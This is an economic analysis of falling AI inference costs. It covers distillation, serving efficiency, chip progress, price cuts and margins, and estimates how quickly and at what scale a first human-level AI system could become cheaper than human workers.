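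General agentic ability, meaning the ability to carry out long and varied tasks without help, may also require a minimum model size. Epoch AI thinks it probably does, however well developers distil. Nobody knows what that size is, though the 2026 models with 3 billion active parameters show that it is not high for coding benchmarks. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student model could match the broad abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

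That makes a hundredfold saving a reasonable upper limit for distilling one teacher into one student, so distillation alone can't justify a forecast that the first human-level system will become a thousand times cheaper to run within two years. Over several years, total costs can fall further than this limit because better data and designs keep producing more capable models at every size.

### Distilling a first human-level system

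The owner of the first human-level system could begin distilling it before anyone else had access. All three methods would be available, because the owner would have the system's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, and the owner would pay only the cost of running the system to generate the training outputs. If the system solved a problem once in a hundred tries, the owner could train a student on the successful try alone, so that the student could solve such problems cheaply in one attempt.

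Outsiders would need a large model's outputs to distil it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from Claude's outputs, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as many as it takes to distil R1. But the owner of a human-level system could sell it only to selected customers or keep it private, and rivals would then have to reach the same level by themselves. Even with the outputs, they would probably need their own large-scale reinforcement learning, since copying answers does not seem to be enough for reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

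A high launch price would slow distillation. The 4 billion tokens that suffice to distill R1 cover many short mathematics problems, but they would cover only about 19 of Claude Fable 5.2's attempts at OWE-Bench's long engineering tasks. Epoch AI imagines that building the web interface for a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first system able to do it. At that price, a thousand examples would cost an outsider $50 million, and a hundred thousand would cost $5 billion. The system's owner would pay less, but generating the examples would still use chips that could be serving customers.

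The saving also depends on why the system is expensive. If it launches at a hundred times a person's wage because the model is enormous, a student a tenth of the size might cut the cost to about ten times the wage. If it is expensive because each job takes months' worth of reasoning, a smaller model that reasons for just as long would still cost a tenth as much, but it would be more likely to make a mistake along the way. In both cases, matching the person's wage would require another tenfold reduction from a better student, fewer tokens, or cheaper ways of producing each token.

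## Serving software, chips and profit margins

The price of an answer can fall even if the model doesn't get smaller. Companies can serve the same model more efficiently, train models to reason in fewer tokens, buy better chips or accept a lower profit margin.

### Why memory limits text generation

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time and read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic.

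*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) defines operational intensity as the number of operations a system performs for each byte it moves from memory. Serving one user takes about two operations per parameter, and each parameter takes up half a byte, so the intensity is about four operations per byte. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips can perform 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so with only one user its processors would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

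Batching reduces this waste because the chips read each parameter once and use it to generate the next token for many users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the saving for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on one of these racks. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 GB, which the rack reads in 0.87 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer therefore requires about 0.87 seconds of reading, shared by every user in the batch.

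Each user also adds some work of their own. For *B* requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the times in milliseconds are approximately:

- memory: 869 + 0.5*B*
- arithmetic: 1.5*B*

The rack can compute while it waits for memory by starting on the next batch's input. The total time is then either the compute time or the memory time, whichever is longer.

| Requests in the batch | Memory time | Arithmetic time | Rack time per request |
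|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 ms | 150 ms | 9.2 ms |
| 300 | 1,019 ms | 450 ms | 3.4 ms |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 2,000 | 1,869 ms | 3,000 ms | 1.5 ms |

Increasing the batch from 100 requests to 869 makes each request about six times cheaper. Beyond 869, arithmetic speed is the limit, so a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per request. These calculations use theoretical times. When Epoch AI compared its model with real tests, the systems achieved about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed.

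In practice, users notice the slowdown from serving more requests at once well before the savings run out. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Vera Rubin, a newer NVIDIA system. With five requests at a time, it generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated about 48,900 tokens a second, 61 times as many, but each user got only 32, about a fifth as many as before, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

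Faster service costs more per token. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the cost of serving the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on NVIDIA's GB300 chips at three speeds. A million tokens cost $0.037 at the slowest speed and $0.115 at the fastest. Studies that track the lowest price may therefore reflect slow service, and someone who needs fast answers could pay several times as much for the same model.

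### Smaller numbers, guessed tokens and saved work

Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the amount of data to read. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 would take up 2,000 GB instead of 500 GB, and a batch of 100 requests would take about 3.5 seconds instead of 0.9. Chips can also perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so using fewer bits helps even when arithmetic limits speed. But a developer who has already gone from 16 bits to four can halve the number only twice more, which leaves a single bit.

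Speculative decoding also uses the idle processors. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks all of them in one pass, keeping only those that match what its own output would have been. Each correct prediction saves a separate reading of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that good versions of this method triple decoding output for a given batch size. They don't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.

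These savings partly overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. Batching and speculative decoding both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so a company that already runs large batches gains less from speculative decoding.

Memory also has to hold the KV cache, the intermediate results that chips store so they don't have to process all the earlier text again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and decoding has to read it too. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version, which requires more arithmetic but much less reading. Even so, long inputs are expensive. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second from requests with 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million a second, one-fortieth as many.

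Caching matters for a human-level system because long projects involve a lot of context. An AI agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so the cache is worth keeping between steps. But SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations can fill the chips' fast memory, and the company serving the model then has to move the cache to slower memory or disks.

WEKA, which sells data-storage software, and the cloud company Nebius tested how much shared storage for the cache can save. According to Nexithon Technologies, they ran 512 coding sessions at a time on eight chips for eight hours. Without the shared storage, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations. With it, the chips generated 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. The gain would be smaller for short conversations. Both companies profit from selling this kind of system.

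Serving software keeps improving after a model's release. SemiAnalysis set up nightly tests to keep track of updates to the main packages, which can come only days apart. Better scheduling can also help. TaiChi, a research system that decides how to divide chips between prefill and decoding, served up to 40% more requests within set response times than the best alternatives. The owner of an expensive new model could adopt such improvements without retraining it.

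### Reasoning in fewer tokens

Models can also solve the same problems with less reasoning. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 27% at its high reasoning setting, using about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached roughly the same score at its low setting with about 5 million.

The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost of the result fell by a factor of only about three, because each token from GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about 5× a year. In this case, a study based on token prices would have wrongly concluded that the cost had risen.

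The example covers one score on one benchmark. Some of the saving comes from comparing a model at the top of its range with a stronger model run at low effort. Developers also train models to be more concise. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Shorter reasoning also keeps the cache small, which makes each remaining token cheaper to generate. But some jobs need many steps however capable the model is, because an agent has to read files, run programs and write out its results. Models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, but Epoch AI suggests that this may require larger models, whose tokens cost more.

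### What better chips contribute

The simplest measure of progress in chips is how much computing a dollar buys. Rahman (2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*) estimated that this amount grows by around 30% a year, based on the release prices of leading chips. The prices include the servers that hold the chips and are adjusted for inflation.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI covers the chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, giving more weight to those that sold most. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

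Both estimates use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, which is a poor guide when memory limits performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, for running AI agents. The GB300's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is only 2.5 times higher. Chips of the same generation each have about 1.9 times as much capacity when connected in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

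In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this index with chip sales data. Total capacity for running agents grew 4.6×, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. Neither figure measures a fall in price, because totals grow whenever companies buy more chips, even if the chips are no better value.

The ratio of the two, 4.6 to 2.6, is more useful for explaining prices. It implies that a given amount of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. If a dollar also bought 49% more computing power, it would have bought more than two and a half times as much agentic work. This estimate is rough because the two sources cover different periods, and one counts total capacity while the other counts new purchases. NVIDIA's advertised best case is larger, with the GB300 costing up to ten times less per million tokens than the H200.

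### Price cuts and profit margins

OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices sharply in the second half of 2026. The largest cut was OpenAI's 80% reduction in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna in July, and Woolf lists several others. The table gives prices per million tokens. A cache read is input that the company has already processed and stored.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
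| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary discount | 21 August | $4 | $20 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2 | $10 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |

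The average price per token on Vercel, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, fell 57% from April to October, but total spending rose.

The Fable price cut is easy to miss because the main prices stayed the same. Woolf estimates that cache reads make up 96% to 99% of coding agents' token costs, which would make Fable 5.1 more than 70% cheaper to use than Fable 5. The saving is smaller if that share refers to the number of tokens rather than spending. For example, a job with 97 million cache reads, 2 million tokens of new input and 1 million of output would have cost $167 with Fable 5 and about $94 with Fable 5.1, a saving of 44%.

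Some of these price cuts reflect lower costs. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. Others look more like responses to competitors. Woolf points out that developers can switch models by changing one setting, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be responding to each other's cuts. OpenAI's own chart showed that Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the 80% reduction.

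Price cuts to models already on sale used to be unusual. *The Price of Progress*, whose data end in November 2025, found only one change in the token price of an existing proprietary model. An existing model's abilities and size stay the same, so a change in its price must have another cause, such as lower serving costs, competition, a promotion or a decision to accept a loss.

Outsiders know little about what it costs to serve these models. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's gross margin on its GPT models was around 50% in May 2026, so serving accounted for about half of the price. At that margin, a million output tokens from Luna, originally priced at $6, would have cost OpenAI $3 to generate. Giving up the entire margin would only have halved the price, but OpenAI cut it to $1.20. Either its original margin on Luna was at least 80%, or serving became much cheaper within weeks, or OpenAI chose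 to sell at a loss.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing about 3× a year. These totals combine the cost of serving customers with that of training and research, so we can't tell from them whether a particular model makes money.

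Prices can also rise without any technical change. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to generate them with a fixed model was growing 3.4×. It expected the shortage to raise prices for large models, but prices mostly fell. The largest models on the list, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, kept main prices of $10 and $50. Less than four weeks after Astra's release, GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much per token as Astra and, according to Woolf, performed about as well.

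### Splitting the fall into causes

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate technical progress from changes in margins. Any company with the right hardware can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of serving it. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open-weight models, the difference may come from shrinking margins on proprietary ones.

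*The Price of Progress* applied this idea to the models on its price-performance frontier. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3× a year for all models and 4.6× for open-weight models. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.15× a year as the effect of competition. The paper then divided the open-weight rate by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left 3.2× a year for what it calls algorithmic progress.

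| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Share of the fall | AIME | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 70% | 3.3× | 48% |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 21% | 1.43× | 15% |
| Competition | 1.15× | 9% | 2.5× | 37% |
| Total | 5.3× | 100% | 11.7× | 100% |

The total is the product of the factors, so each factor's share is calculated from its logarithm. The two benchmarks give almost the same rate of algorithmic progress, and competition accounts for nearly all of the difference between their totals.

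*The Price of Progress* makes a mistake in its hardware step. Rahman found that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, so computing that costs $1 now would cost 1/1.3 of a dollar, or about $0.77, a year later. The paper instead treats this result as a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a fixed amount of computing, which would bring the cost down to $0.70. It should therefore have divided by 1.3 rather than by 1.43 (1/0.70).

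| Hardware factor | Algorithms, GPQA Diamond | Algorithms, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Rahman's rate) | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| 1.43× (the paper's figure) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 1.49× (Epoch AI's newer rate) | 3.1× | 3.1× |

The correction barely changes the conclusion, and the newer estimate of chip progress happens to bring the result back close to the published one. A bigger problem is that the hardware factor measures only peak speed per dollar. "Algorithms" is whatever remains after removing hardware and competition, so it includes any gains from faster memory and better connections between chips, along with distillation, better training data, serving software and shorter reasoning. The split doesn't separate these contributions. For long agentic jobs, chips probably account for more of the fall in cost than this split attributes to them.

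The competition term is the least certain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval for open-weight models runs from 2.2× to 9.6×, almost the same as the interval for all models, so the data are consistent with competition having no effect. The AIME intervals overlap too, though less. Proprietary models may also have improved faster for technical reasons, in which case the method would wrongly attribute some of that progress to competition.

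The choice of models matters even more. Using all open-weight models instead of only frontier ones reduces the GPQA rate from 4.6× to 1.2× a year. After the paper's hardware adjustment, the algorithmic term falls to 0.85×, which would implausibly mean that algorithms had become less efficient. The low figure more likely reflects models built for other purposes. Even so, the estimate of about 3× a year is rough.

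### What would still work for a single owner

If one company owned the first human-level system and could not get as many chips as it wanted, competition would do little to lower the price until a rival caught up. If the split is roughly right, the remaining causes would still reduce the cost of serving by about 4.6× a year on either benchmark. Without competition, a forecast based on GPQA Diamond would change little, but one based on the AIME would change a lot.

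The company could still use lower precision, speculative decoding, better caching, shorter reasoning and distillation. The savings from batching would depend on how many jobs it ran at once. A company with a thousand copies of the model working on its own research could fill large batches without outside customers. A company with only enough chips for a few copies would save much less by batching, though speculative decoding would help more with small batches.

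Better chips would still each do more work, but a chip shortage could stop that from lowering the cost of inference. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If demand for a human-level system grew faster than that, the price of chips could rise. Even a company that already owned its chips would have to include in its costs what it could earn by using them for something else.

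Efficiency would still matter in that situation. If new software let a rack run twice as many copies while the rent for a rack also doubled, each copy would cost as much as before, but the company would have twice as many. A chip shortage would also give AI companies more reason to make serving more efficient, and Epoch AI expects them to put more effort into it.

A company that designs its own chips could avoid paying another chip company's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. The comparison favors Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but what NVIDIA charges customers for the GB300. However, what Google pays is the relevant figure for its own costs.

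An owner with no competitors might pass little of these savings on to customers, but it could run the system for its own work at cost.

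## Estimating when a costly first system becomes cheap and how many copies could run

How long a first human-level system would stay expensive depends on its launch price and how fast that price falls. Combined with a budget, these figures also give a rough estimate of how many copies could work at once. The launch price is harder to estimate than the rate of decline because nobody has built the system. The best evidence is what the most capable models cost when they are new.

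### Why new abilities may launch at a high price

Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by getting them to produce longer outputs, such as more reasoning or more calls to other software. If he is right, launch prices will be high. Developers can spread the cost of training over many users, but not the cost of longer outputs, so an ability that depends on them stays expensive however many people use it.

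Ord also argues that developers can't easily avoid this cost by training more. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts showing how the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing at the time of answering. About 100 times more computing at the time of answering raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. About 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33% to around 66%, a little over half as much. At that rate, a gain of 60 percentage points would need roughly 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

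Denain, who wrote Epoch AI's reply to Ord, doubts the 10,000× figure. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, and the slopes are based on only a handful of points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although the researchers used far less computing than OpenAI did. Doubling the slope would cut 10,000× to 100×, making the two ways of using computing about equally effective.

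Denain accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more reinforcement learning does not seem to fit extra steps into each pass through the model. This part of the argument matters most for launch prices, because someone who wants a newly possible task done has to pay for a long output.

### What METR's tasks cost

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Horizons grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours in about seven years. According to Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, models grew about 4,000 times larger over the same period and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

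If an agent's tasks become three times longer and three times more expensive, the agent still costs the same relative to a person. To check whether costs were growing faster than task length, Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending. He divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work.

Ord looked at two points on each model's curve: the "sweet spot", where the cost per hour is lowest, and the "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. On the chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour at best.

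| Model and point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4, start of its final plateau | $13 | – |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | – |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | $525 |

Between the two rows, GPT-5's tasks became 2.7 times longer and about 25 times more expensive. Finished work would cost even more, because an agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. If a buyer could retry until o3 succeeded, each completed 1.5-hour task would cost $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for the engineer.

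The models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses would fall further and further behind METR's headline trend.

The evidence looks weaker than that. METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, which account for most of the expensive points, from the price of o1, an expensive predecessor. Ord suspected that these models' curves were several times too high. He also had only a few models and did not fit a trend in hourly cost against release date.

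Dividing spending by the horizon can also overstate the cost of a typical task. METR's curves show the horizon a model reaches under a spending limit for each task. Raising the limit may lengthen the horizon because the model completes a few much longer tasks. Suppose a model does most two-hour tasks for $5, but its measured horizon reaches two hours only when a $200 limit lets it finish some eight-hour tasks too. Ord's method would give a cost of $100 an hour, but a typical two-hour task would cost $2.50 an hour. Ord's figures are therefore closer to upper limits than to estimates of what buyers would pay.

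### How long the burden lasts

Every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis covers launch prices, not what happens afterwards. Denain estimates that costs then fall by very roughly 5× to 10× a year. At 10× a year, the $50,000 web interface in his example would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

The example uses the faster end of the range. If costs fell 5× a year instead, the same job would cost $2,000 after two years, four times as much as in the example. Roodman and Bye also start from $50,000, which they give as the price of a new car, and reach $296 after two years at 13× a year.

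Denain acknowledges that the fall in inference costs could slow or be partly illusory, because developers can shrink a model only so far and heavily distilled models are brittle. These problems would show up in long, varied jobs such as work on an economic model's interface.

He also credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that a launch price matters only in comparison with what people would charge. If a consultancy would charge $100,000 for the interface, an AI that does the job for $50,000 is already cheap at launch.

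Ord and Denain disagree less than it first appears, because Ord also expects expensive abilities to become affordable after a wait. He worries that the waits will grow, which could happen even with the fast price declines Denain describes. Suppose that launch prices tripled each year relative to human pay, while the price of any one ability fell 10× a year. Each year's new abilities would then take about 0.48 years (ln 3 ÷ ln 10) longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable abilities would advance about two thirds as fast as the best abilities available at any price, or half as fast if each ability's price fell only 3× a year.

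### Current systems and human pay

Newer figures suggest that an hour of a leading model's time costs about as much as an hour of a professional's. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that AI companies could earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of upcoming computing capacity served customers at current prices. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 8 October, reports that the same capacity could run 30 million to 60 million agents based on Claude Fable 5. If the two ranges belong together, both ends imply a price of about $50 for each hour that an agent runs:

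$2.6 trillion ÷ (20% × 30 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $50

An hour of an agent's time can produce more or less than an hour of human work. Agents can work much faster than people, so $50 may buy several human hours' worth of work on a task the agent does well, but it may buy no usable work on a task the agent keeps getting wrong.

Some employers already spend a substantial fraction of a salary on tokens. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may use up to $300 worth a day. For someone paid $100 an hour, that is more than a third of a day's pay. This spending shows that companies will pay such sums to supplement an engineer's work, but not that an agent could do the job alone.

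METR has tried comparing people and agents by results, using a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps since May 2024. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain would cost roughly $2,500.

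An agent that costs $50 an hour could spend about 50 hours on a 1% gain before it cost more than a person would, though METR considers the figure for human cost very uncertain. The six models METR tested had made only small contributions, so ability is still the main limit for this kind of research.

This evidence does not establish the launch price of a human-level system. The calculations below assume prices of $1,000 and $10,000 for each hour of human work, to test the effect of a costly start. The lower price is 20 times the implied $50 for an hour of Fable 5. It is plausible because Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running record-holding models through a benchmark rose 3× to 18× a year. If hourly prices rose that fast, they would go from $50 to $1,000 in one to three years. However, a human-level system could also launch below $100 an hour and never go through a costly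 period.

### Time until wage parity

If the launch price is *P*, the person's wage is *W* and the annual fall factor is *f*, the price after *t* years is *P* ÷ *f*ᵗ. Setting this equal to *W* gives the time until wage parity:

*t* = ln(*P* ÷ *W*) ÷ ln(*f*)

Both prices have to refer to the same amount of work. A system that costs $1,000 an hour to run but works ten times as fast as a human costs $100 for the work a human does in an hour, so it would match a $100 hourly wage at launch.

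For a person paid $100 an hour, the waits are:

| How fast the price falls | Launch at $1,000 an hour | Launch at $10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing with age, from 75× a year to 4.7× after two years | 0.6 years | 1.4 years |
| 13× a year | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 10× a year | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 5× a year | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.73 log points a year (2.1×) | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
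| 0.51 log points a year (1.7×) | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |
| No fall in the cost of a task | never | never |

At any constant rate of decline, a launch price of $10,000 takes twice as long to reach $100 as a launch price of $1,000, because it must fall tenfold twice instead of once. An error in the launch price therefore matters much less when prices fall quickly. A tenfold error shifts the estimate by 11 months if prices fall 13× a year, but by four and a half years if they fall 1.7× a year.

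The slowing path gives the shortest waits because most of each wait falls in the period when a new level gets cheaper fastest. This path assumes that the rate of decline falls in a straight line. If the rate instead shrinks by a constant proportion, the waits are 0.6 and 1.5 years, so the exact shape of the slowdown makes little difference to the waits.

The two slowest rates come from the original and revised versions of Zhu's index of average prices, so a buyer who can switch to the cheapest adequate model should see prices fall faster. The last row reflects Zhu's withdrawn result on the price of a completed task, so it is a limiting case that no measurement currently supports.

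One company might also own the only human-level system, so competition would not lower prices. The MIT group's breakdown of price declines implies a fall of about 4.6× a year without competition. At that rate, the waits for the owner's cost to match a wage would be 1.5 and 3.0 years. Customers could wait longer if the owner kept its price high.

Checking the work delays parity further. If an attempt at an hour's worth of work costs *C*, checking it costs *H*, and a share *p* of attempts is good enough, the AI matches the hourly wage *W* when *C* falls to *pW* − *H*. If 90% of attempts are acceptable and checking costs $10, *C* has to fall to $80 instead of $100, which takes only about a month longer when costs fall 13× a year. If only half of attempts are acceptable and checking costs $40, *C* has to fall to $10, and the wait doubles to 1.8 years. If checking costs $50 or more in that second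 case, even a free system would not be cheaper than the person. A truly human-level system should be closer to the 90% case.

The system's price would also fall to the level of human pay at different times in different occupations. With a launch price of $1,000 and a fall of 13× a year, the system would cost the same as someone paid $400 an hour after about four months, someone paid $100 after 11 months, and someone paid $25 after 17 months. Prices tend to drop in steps, often when a new model comes out, so any of these dates could be wrong by several months even if the average rate is right.

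### How many copies a budget can run

Keeping one copy running all year takes 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours. The number of copies that a budget can run nonstop is therefore

copies = yearly budget ÷ (hourly cost × 8,760)

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure gives a realistic budget. It is close to $40 billion a year, according to You, based on the third quarter of 2026. If a copy works at human speed and costs $1,000 an hour, that budget would pay for about 4,600 copies running nonstop. Each would work 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so together they would match about 19,000 full-time employees. At $10,000 an hour, the budget would pay for only about 460 copies.

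The number of copies then grows as the hourly cost falls. The table's last column assumes that the budget also grows 4× a year, the growth rate You found for Anthropic's spending.

| How fast the hourly cost falls from $1,000 | Copies after 1 year, $40 billion budget | Copies after 2 years, $40 billion budget | Copies after 2 years, budget growing 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× a year | 7,600 | 13,000 | 200,000 |
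| 3× a year | 14,000 | 41,000 | 660,000 |
| 4.6× a year | 21,000 | 97,000 | 1.5 million |
| 13× a year | 59,000 | 770,000 | 12 million |
| Slowing with age | 170,000 | 1.6 million | 26 million |

The 13× row may overstate how many copies the system's owner could run. Market prices can fall because profit margins shrink, but smaller margins don't reduce the owner's cost of running copies for its own work. If the market price fell 13× a year only because rivals forced margins down, the owner could run few extra copies. The 4.6× row excludes the effect of competition and gives an eighth as many copies after two years.

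On the other hand, the owner could run more copies at launch if $1,000 an hour were the list price. With a gross margin of 50%, each hour would cost the owner $500, and the same budget would run about 9,100 copies.

The $40 billion also pays for training, research and serving existing customers. Using all of it to run copies would mean stopping everything else, which a company might consider if the copies were good enough at research. Some companies are already using more AI in their own research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

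Anthropic may also be paying unusually high prices for computing. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), $5 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter spending was for short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than similar computing bought under multi-year agreements. The same budget could run more copies once the company replaced these commitments with multi-year agreements.

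### Whether spending can keep growing

Two years of growth at 4× a year would take the budget from $40 billion to $640 billion, far more than Anthropic has committed to spend. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, an average of a little over $100 billion a year. If costs fell 13× a year, a budget of $105 billion would allow about 2 million copies after two years instead of 12 million.

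These commitments do not cap the company's spending, since it can sign more contracts if its revenue grows. But its finances were already stretched. It made a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, although revenue was about 12 times higher than a year earlier. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported that computing costs had risen to 58% of revenue, from 48% in the previous quarter.

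Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic as a case study in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Broadcom's support for the $63 billion deal fits this view, because a supplier accepted some of the risk. Lenders would presumably be even more willing to lend once a human-level system existed. Few customers might be able to afford the system at first, but lenders could still finance it if they expected its price to fall as the prices of earlier systems had.

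An older forecast shows how much these counts depend on the assumed hourly cost. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human speed. If that company spent $160 billion a year on computing, four times Anthropic's late-2026 rate, 6% would come to about $1.10 per copy per hour, or about 2 cents for an hour's worth of human thinking. The forecast allowed for large gains in efficiency before then, so its system had already become cheap.

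### Chips and memory as a ceiling

The supply of chips limits how much computing a company can buy, however large its budget. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5× a year by You's estimate, well below the 4× growth in Anthropic's spending. If a dollar bought the same amount of computing every year, a company whose spending grew 4× a year would increase its share of new chips by 1.6× a year. If it started with a tenth of them, it would need all of them in just under five years, or sooner if each dollar bought more computing over time.

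For now, a company can increase its computing power faster than the total supply grows by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing does not go to frontier AI, and estimates OpenAI's share at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Broadcom shipped more than that, about 2 million H100-equivalents, in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Once a few companies held most of the supply, though, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production enough to avoid that limit would require dramatic economic changes.

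High-bandwidth memory is the main constraint on making more of these chips. It sits next to the processor and holds the model's parameters and the KV cache. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. Li and Bye therefore used memory to estimate how many agents the world could run:

1. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027.
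2. They worked out how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 the memory would allow manufacturers to make.
3. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents that each could run at the same time, using serving tests and the cost of an hour of agent time.

An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. The estimate was 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, they would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye compare this with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

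The number of agents that could run depends more on the model than on the supply of memory. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, which is at least 30 times as many as with Fable 5.

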